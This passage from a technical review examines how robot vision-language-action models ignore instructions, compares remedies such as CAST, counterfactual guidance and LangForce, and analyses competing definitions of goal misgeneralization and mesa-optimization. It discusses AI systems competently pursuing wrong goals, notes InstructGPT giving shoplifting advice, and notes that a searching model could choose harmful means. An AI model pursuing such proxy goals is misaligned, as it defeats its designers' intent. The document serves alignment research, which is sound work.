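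Eleven people checked 440 of the generated labels and judged about 70% of the alternative instructions correct. Most errors concerned how the movement related to the scene, and some alternative endings would probably have led to a collision. The trained robot still avoided obstacles well.

The method needs no new demonstrations, but the developers have to query a large model many times, train the small policy and then retrain the robot's model. It also produces no new images, so the robot never sees where an alternative ending would have taken it. This may explain why success in a set of hallway tasks fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and to 43% at night when a person walked in front of the robot. The robot often failed because it didn't return to its task after avoiding the person.

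### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance, the remedy of Fang and colleagues, corrects a trained policy while it is working. At each planning step, the robot computes its next movements twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The difference between the two is an estimate of what the instruction contributes, and the method enlarges it:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

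Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Larger values push the movement further in the direction the instruction indicates. The technique comes from image generators, which use it to follow a written description more closely.

Suppose the familiar object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. The policy moves the arm 4 cm to the right without an instruction and 1 cm to the right with one, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the left. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 makes it 4.5 cm, and the arm moves 0.5 cm to the left, towards the requested object. With ω = 3, it would move 5 cm to the left. Too large a value makes the movements inaccurate. The team settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more heavily on the scene.

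The method comes in two versions. One runs the same model with the instruction deleted, so it needs no training. The other uses a separate model that trained without any instructions. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that asks for new tasks in familiar scenes:

| Model | Task | No guidance | Same model without instruction | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | instructed | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
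| OpenVLA-OFT | familiar | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| π0 | instructed | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| π0 | familiar | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | instructed | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| π0.5 | familiar | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Guidance reduced success on the familiar task much more than it increased success on the instructed one. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the familiar task 24.7 percentage points less often and the instructed one only 8.5 points more often, so in many of the episodes that guidance changed, the robot must have completed neither. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't give the model a skill it lacks.

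The results on a physical robot were better. Guidance raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object by 9.4 points and its task completion rate by 17.2 points, while its performance on the practised tasks held up. Guidance also added to the effect of extra demonstrations. On the four neglected tasks, it raised the number of successes from 3 to 8 out of 40 with no extra demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one per task, and from 22 to 30 with two.

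Guidance moderately increases the time the robot takes to plan its next movements. Planning took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the same model run twice, and 133 with the separate model. The separate model also nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, and needed about three hours of training on eight high-end processors for LIBERO.

Fang and colleagues also tested a method that is standard for image generators, in which a single model learns to work both with and without an instruction because training deletes the instruction from some examples at random. On the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-CF, π0.5 trained and guided this way carried out the instruction in only 3.7% of episodes, compared with 24.4% for the unguided model. It carried out the familiar task in 86.5% of episodes, compared with 56.9%. Deleting instructions gave the model more practice at acting on the scene alone.

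### Enlarging a wrong response

Guidance of this kind amplifies every effect of the instruction, including mistaken ones. For example, if the instruction makes the arm return to where the requested object used to be, a larger ω strengthens that tendency.

The results on the Object tasks of LIBERO-CF fit this concern. On LIBERO Object, π0 tends to respond to an instruction by going to a remembered place, and its success on the new instructions was 0.0% both without guidance and with the separate model. π0.5, which sometimes follows the object itself, improved from 5.8% to 18.0%. We would expect this pattern if guidance corrects an ignored instruction but not a memorised response, though other differences between the models could also explain it.

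Zhang and colleagues designed their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, to deal with this problem. It builds on their finding that the instruction affects the arm of π0.5 by two routes: through the image, which helps the arm find the object, and directly, which draws it to the old place. At each step of generating a movement, the network predicts a direction v. The method repeats the prediction with each route blocked and uses the differences to measure what each contributes:

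- v_image = v − the prediction when the main camera's image tokens can't attend to the names of objects;
- v_direct = v − the prediction when the action tokens can't attend to the instruction.

It then strengthens one contribution and removes the other:

v_new = v + a · v_image − b · v_direct

Zhang and colleagues set b to 1, which subtracts the whole direct effect, and a controls how much the route through the image counts.

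A simplified example shows how this differs from amplifying the whole instruction. Let positive numbers mean movement towards the object's current position and negative numbers movement towards its old one. Suppose the image route contributes +2, the direct route contributes −3, the prediction without an instruction is 0, and the effects add. The ordinary prediction is then −1, so the arm goes to the old position. Amplifying the whole instruction with ω = 1.5 gives −1.5, which is worse. Separating the routes with a = 1 gives −1 + 2 + 3 = +4, so the arm goes to the object.

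Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on the tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. With the formula, the robot reached the object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%, with little loss on the original tasks. The formula requires no training, but it uses three predictions at each step instead of one. It also requires access to the network's attention weights, so developers can't use it with a model they can reach only through a remote service.

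### Changing the training objective

Lian and colleagues use the comparison between acting with and without the instruction during training instead. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 special tokens, called latent action queries, to a vision-language model. The part of the network that generates movements receives only the model's output for these tokens. In the kind of model they use, each token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so the order determines what the queries contain:

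- image, queries, instruction: the queries reflect only the scene;
- image, instruction, queries: the queries reflect both.

Training runs both orders and minimises

L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_scene − 0.1 L_ratio

L_both and L_scene are the errors in predicting the recorded movements. The errors from the scene-only order do not alter the shared vision-language model, which stops it from learning the shortcut by that path. L_ratio is meant to reward movements that reveal the instruction:

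L_ratio = log p(instruction | image, queries) − log p(instruction | image)

The justification for this last term has a gap. Lian and colleagues treat the queries as a stand-in for the movement, but in the formula the queries come from the scene-only order, so the network computes them from the image alone. They can't contain anything about the instruction that isn't already in the image, so the term may mainly train the network to recognise which tasks a scene allows.

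Whatever the mechanism, the trained model succeeded in 66.5% of 480 trials over four tasks in SimplerEnv, the simulation that looks different from the training recordings. The standard model of the same design succeeded in 55.2%. This gain shows better performance in unfamiliar-looking scenes, but it doesn't show that the model follows the instruction when it conflicts with the scene. Training has to process both orders, but the robot runs only the second when it acts, so the method adds no delay or memory use at that stage.

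### Matching the remedy to the error

The robot methods address different errors, so a gain on one benchmark says little about whether a method would help a given robot:

| Method | Main gain | Main cost | Ignored instruction | Memorised response to an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST (Glossop and colleagues) | about double the success rate when several tasks are plausible | generating labels and retraining | yes | only if the recordings show the object in different places |
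| Counterfactual Action Guidance (Fang and colleagues) | +8.5 points for π0.5 on new instructions, +0.8 for π0 | 1.6 to 1.7 times the planning time, up to twice the memory | partly | no, and may strengthen it |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance (Zhang and colleagues) | +24.2 points for π0.5 on moved objects | three predictions per step instead of one | not its target | yes, if the model can still locate the object |
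| LangForce (Lian and colleagues) | +11.3 points in unfamiliar-looking scenes | both orders in training, nothing extra when acting | its aim, though SimplerEnv doesn't test it directly | not its target |

The CAST entry on memorised responses is an inference from how the method works. CAST varies the instruction for a given image but doesn't move any objects. If the milk is in the same place in every recording, a network can learn to link the word "milk" with that place and still fit all the alternative endings. Recordings from many different kitchens would make this less likely.

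Training on recordings that vary both the requested task and the positions of the objects would address both errors, because neither the scene nor a remembered place would then predict the right movement. For a model like π0, this may be the only remedy considered here that could work. Its attention doesn't link an object's name to the object's new position, and blocking either of the two routes never brought its gripper to the moved object, so guidance probably has no correct signal to amplify.

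## When a lost conflict counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently, so following the correlate in a conflict trial is not enough to show it. Researchers define this requirement differently, and the same agent can meet one definition but not another.

### Low reward and goal-seeking behaviour

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and behaves there more like an agent than a device. They took this distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). A device is a table that gives an action for each situation, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent chooses whichever actions best serve a goal.

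Each description gives a probability to a trajectory τ, the sequence of the system's moves:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight that each goal or device has before the observer sees any behaviour. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

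Suppose something walks 12 steps through a loop-free maze of 400 squares and ends at a dead end. Any square could be its goal, so each has a weight of 1/400. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to make mistakes at an unknown rate. Averaging over all possible rates gives a 12-step path with no mistakes a probability of 1/13, so p_agent is about 1/13 × 1/400 = 0.00019, ignoring small contributions from other goals.

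A device sees only its last move and the type of square ahead. If it meets a situation n times and makes the four possible moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that situation contributes a factor of

3! n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

In a straight corridor, the walker meets one situation 12 times and always moves right, which gives 3! × 12!/15! = 0.0022. Now suppose that the walker follows a winding path and turns at four forks where the square ahead is open, so that nothing the device can see explains the turns. The walker meets two situations six times each, and in each situation it goes straight four times and turns twice. Each situation contributes 0.00079, and the product is 0.0000006.

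| Path | p_agent | p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight corridor | 0.00019 | 0.0022 | 8% |
| four turns at open forks | 0.00019 | 0.0000006 | 99.7% |

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers possible. Reducing the number of possible goals from 400 to 4 raises the probability for the straight walk from 8% to 90%. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

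### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths that a rule-based program generated instead of a trained network. For the misgeneralizing policy, the program took the shortest route to the goal's old position, to match what the maze agents had done. For the capability failure, it moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a memorised route, which it then followed.

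| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap of 15.9 means the path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent description. The successful policies get the same result because the formula measures only whether behaviour looks goal-directed. Only the misgeneralizing policy's low reward distinguishes it from them. For the capability failure, the rounded figures give 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, so the reported 0.0674 must come from a slightly smaller gap before rounding.

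The formula gives the expected answers, but on paths designed to be clear examples. A system can get a low probability of being an agent in two ways. Random movement fits both the device and agent descriptions badly, with scores of 72 and 69. But when Orseau and colleagues had a system run in circles for 25 steps, it scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, because a simple routine explained its movement very well. The formula would therefore classify a competent routine that lost a conflict as a device, along with aimless wandering.

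Langosco and colleagues did not compute the formula for their CoinRun or maze networks. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

### A definition for any learning system

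The definition of Shah and colleagues doesn't use rewards or a probability of being an agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new situation if

- the system is capable of achieving the intended goal there;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system already performs the corresponding task well. A system is capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well much faster than they could teach it from scratch, for example by changing the prompt or training it a little more. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional. They require capability because they regard a system that can't carry out the intended goal as a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. The definition by Langosco and colleagues has no such condition.

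The definition covers any learning system, including one without a neural network. In one example, an assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night flights that explain a customer's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which fit her past choices equally well, and books expensive night flights. It still counts as capable of booking what she wants, because changing the weights would be enough. No change of weights would let it find the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its three features records that.

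Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization broadly enough to include image classifiers that detect a ruler instead of a tumour, or snow instead of a wolf. Saying that such a classifier pursues a goal means little more than saying that it reliably computes the wrong thing.

### A definition for agents that are told their task

A master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam limits the term to systems that make a sequence of decisions, and treats them as choosing among several tasks. Suppose that c₁ is the requested task, c₂ is another task that could come up in the test, and M measures success at a task. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, for some pair of tasks,

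average M(c₂) when told c₁ > average M(c₁) when told c₁

The inequality suits agents with a goal input, because experimenters can read both sides directly from the results of a conflict test. But an agent can satisfy it without pursuing either task competently, for example by completing the requested task in 1% of episodes and another task in 2%. The thesis describes capable pursuit as doing significantly better at a task than at most others, but the inequality leaves this out.

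*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested the robot model OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO Object scenes with the instruction for a different task. The model completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The inequality holds by two points, but the model most often failed at both tasks. Fang and colleagues had found a clear case on the Object tasks of LIBERO-CF, where the same model never completed the instructed task and nearly always completed the familiar one. The two studies may have used different instructions or versions of the model, so a verdict from the inequality applies to a particular test, not to the model in general.

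### Four cases under three definitions

The three definitions classify the earlier cases as follows:

| Case | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Amsterdam thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | yes, if "reach the end" explains it better than a routine | yes, if it could quickly learn to collect the coin | needs adapting, because nobody tells the agent its task |
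| Maze agent takes the yellow gem | yes, if the line was the goal | only if it can detect the red line | needs adapting, for the same reason |
| Robot repeats the familiar task | uncertain, because nobody has computed the formula | yes for π0.5, doubtful for OpenVLA-OFT | yes for both on average |
| Robot treats "red" as "down" | probably not, because a routine explains it | yes, if it can find the red object | yes |

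CoinRun is a famous example of goal misgeneralization, but whether it meets the formal definition depends on which rewards the observer considers. The agent may have learned a goal, such as getting to the right-hand end, or only a routine of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. The test with the passable wall slightly favours the routine, since the agent kept going. However, an observer could also describe the agent as maximising a reward for progress to the right, which would count as a goal.

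Shah and colleagues list CoinRun among their examples, but it doesn't obviously meet the capability condition. The best evidence that it does comes from the ACE experiment, in which the agent collected more coins after further training only 0.05% as long as the original. The tuning was quick, but the agent's performance was still far from good.

Whether choosing the yellow gem counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the capability condition. An agent that detects objects only in the green colour channel can't see a red line on a black background. It can navigate to any object it sees, so Langosco and colleagues would have reason to call it a goal-seeking agent that chose the wrong object. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it may lack the ability to pursue the red line, which would make its choice a capability failure. Their definition sets no limit on how much retraining counts as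 quick tuning.

The definitions also rank robots differently. OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest case under the thesis's inequality, because on LIBERO-CF it hardly ever carried out the instructed task and usually did the familiar one. But it still failed most of the instructed tasks after Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the Spatial scenes, so the evidence that it could do them at all is weak. Removing the target doubled average success across the three models in that test, from 20.0% to 40.0%, but the average doesn't show that OpenVLA-OFT satisfies the capability condition least.

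In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, GR00T-N1.6 rarely picked the right object when the instruction named a colour. A table with two entries, "red: move down" and "blue: move up", would explain its choices, and such a table is what Orseau and colleagues mean by a device. If its misses were grasps at the other object, the robot mostly picked up the blue object when told "red", which makes the model a strong case of goal misgeneralization under the thesis's inequality. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, so the same behaviour could count as pursuing the lower object if a little tuning would let the robot find the red one.

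### When the intended goal is unclear

Langosco and colleagues call the choice of the yellow gem a misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines, and nothing in training determines whether it was. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line, but the test has no yellow line, so the test designer has to decide what counts as success. In CoinRun, by contrast, the game still gives a reward of 10 for the coin after the coin has moved, so the training reward already defines success in the test.

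A goal input removes much of this ambiguity, but instructions can be unclear too. The thesis treats a task description as a compressed message that can fit several intentions. An experimenter can reduce the problem by deciding before the test which outcome counts as correct.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the training feedback was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the raters had been told to put helpfulness first. In a post about the paper, they propose asking how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal during training. If the raters would have preferred the refusal, the case is goal misgeneralization. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the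 feedback was wrong and the model learned what it was taught. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings would have varied a lot, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

### Habit or goal

The maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest a different objection, that an apparent preference may only reflect how the agent perceives the maze. An agent that goes to the yellow gem may be responding to brightness in one colour channel and have no preference for yellow. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in Keys and Chests, a maze game that rewards opening chests. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. It also occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed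 what it had already collected, so it does not seem to have been pursuing keys just to open chests.

One reply is that these definitions treat a goal as a way of describing behaviour. Shah and colleagues don't require the system to have a desire, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* traces the approach of Orseau and colleagues to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On that view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals. We can only ask how useful it is to describe the system as having them.

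Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat and the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing its calculations would take a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a lot about its play. A description in terms of goals can therefore be useful even for a system that only reacts.

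This reply seems right, but it also implies that we should prefer the description that predicts behaviour better. In the mazes, many agents chose a green line over the yellow gem. "Prefers yellow" fails to predict this, while knowing which colour channel the agents detect helps explain it. The goal description is still useful, because these agents quickly reached whatever they detected, even in new mazes. The most accurate description combines the two, with perception determining the target and a general skill getting the agent there.

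### Mixed drives

Alex Turner, who led the study of the cheese-maze network, suggests that the agent learned several drives that become stronger in different situations, for instance near the cheese or near the corner. He therefore rejects the picture that a conflict trial's result can suggest, in which the agent pursues either the goal or its correlate. In a comment on the study, he also criticises the idea that training selects policies for maximum reward and that inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions, only break ties. In the mazes where the cheese lay anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 block, going to the corner often didn't earn the reward. Turner argues that if reward took priority, the agent should always have gone to the cheese. He concludes that the result refutes very confident versions of the view that training selects for goals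 that maximise reward.

Another commenter asked whether anyone holds the tie-breaker view, because on that view a network that memorised the training data would nearly always win. Langosco and colleagues don't seem to hold it. They write that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive biases, and they were somewhat surprised that their agent kept heading for the corner even when this no longer guaranteed a reward.

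Turner's evidence counts strongly against a single simple goal, but less strongly against selection by reward. A policy that goes to the upper right and then to any cheese nearby could earn the full reward in every training maze, though neither drive would be enough alone. The test mazes would then show what this policy does when the cheese is far away. To show that training had missed policies with a higher reward, Turner would need to show that the agent did worse than it could have in the training mazes.

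Mixed drives also matter for the formula. Orseau and colleagues drew a path that headed for a magenta balloon and turned towards a green one before reaching it. They scored it as a device, as an agent with one fixed goal, and as an agent that may occasionally change goals:

| Description | −log probability |
|---|---|
| device | 64.5 |
| agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
| agent that may change goals | 30.3 |

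Langosco and colleagues' formula could misclassify a mouse that sets off for the corner and then turns aside for cheese. The formula allows only one goal, which makes the mouse's path look like a device's. The path is clearly an agent's if the goal can change, but they left out the version of the formula that allows this.

### Several proxies for one choice

Even if an agent pursues a wrong goal, one conflict test rarely identifies it. In Langosco and colleagues' formula, the probability of a goal R after observing behaviour τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the goal's prior probability. Two goals that make the observed path equally likely therefore keep the relative weights they had before the test. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" lead to the same run. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall passable, but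 they say that showing a plausible wrong goal exists was enough for their purposes.

That is a reasonable standard for claiming that the agent is not pursuing the coin, but claiming that it is pursuing the right-hand end needs further tests. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and some differences between those goals don't matter. For example, their flight assistant's choices would also fit a cost weight of 0.999 instead of 1. Other differences matter a good deal. For example, a robot that remembers a place and one that remembers a movement may do the same thing until an object blocks the way.

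### Why a lost conflict doesn't show mesa-optimization

Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. If that objective differs from the designer's, the model could look for new ways to achieve it, which is why the idea is prominent in discussions of AI risk. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

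The tests record where the agent goes, but many internal processes could produce the same route. A network that has learned a large set of reactions, such as "jump at a ledge" and "otherwise move right", would run past the coin just as reliably as one that compares possible plans. Similarly, AlphaGo's skilful play doesn't imply that its network searches.

Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. A model might search for ways to achieve the objective its designers intended and still choose harmful means. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the learned model searches with an explicitly represented objective. The two accounts differ over models that search for the right objective, but they agree that misgeneralization doesn't require an internal search. Evidence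 for mesa-optimization would have to come from inside the network, for example from finding where it represents possible actions and compares their results.

### Evidence for a goal

*Discovering Agents* uses adaptation to distinguish agents from systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. An experimenter can test for adaptation by blocking an agent's usual route to the correlate's target and seeing whether it finds another. The maze network passed an informal version of this test by going left in a hand-made maze where that was the way to the top right corner. In CoinRun, a level whose right-hand end can be reached only by first going left would distinguish an agent that aims for the end from one that just moves right. For GR00T-N1.6, the experimenter could put the red and blue objects side by side.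 If "red" still sent the arm down towards an empty part of the table, the word would be triggering a fixed movement.

The detour can be longer than necessary. Orseau and colleagues drew a path that took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Their formula still classified the path as an agent's, because a path was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident.

A single pairing can't distinguish a preference for yellow from an inability to see red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore tested agents on up to 14 combinations, and in Brown and Young's larger set of pairs, one ranking predicted most of an agent's choices. An agent whose choices fit a stable ranking is probably not choosing at random. But an agent that responds to brightness in one channel would also choose consistently, so consistency doesn't answer the objection about habit. Repeating the pairs at different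 distances and in different parts of the maze would help show whether the ranking changes with the situation, as Turner's account predicts.

Even if researchers can read an object's position from a network's internal values, the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes, as Zhang and colleagues did by blocking the routes from the instruction to the arm. The most persuasive result would be an agent that heads for a different target with its skills intact, since that would suggest that the network handles the goal separately from the means of reaching it. Changing a single value in the maze network came close to this, often redirecting the mouse.

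Behavioural measurements can narrow down the possibilities before anyone examines the network's internals. *ManipScope* (2026) measured how much a colour word changed the first movement of twelve trained robot models. In nine of them, the change was at least about three times the variation between repeated runs. It then compared cases in which the requested block stayed in the same place, so a robot heading for the block should start moving similarly in each. Only LingBot-VA did so, with a difference of 0.039 radians, equal to its variation between repeats. π0.5 was in between, with a difference of 0.092 radians, compared with 0.053 between repeats and 0.160 when the layout changed. In most of the others, the colour word altered the movement without directing it towards the block, which fits a trigger better than a goal.
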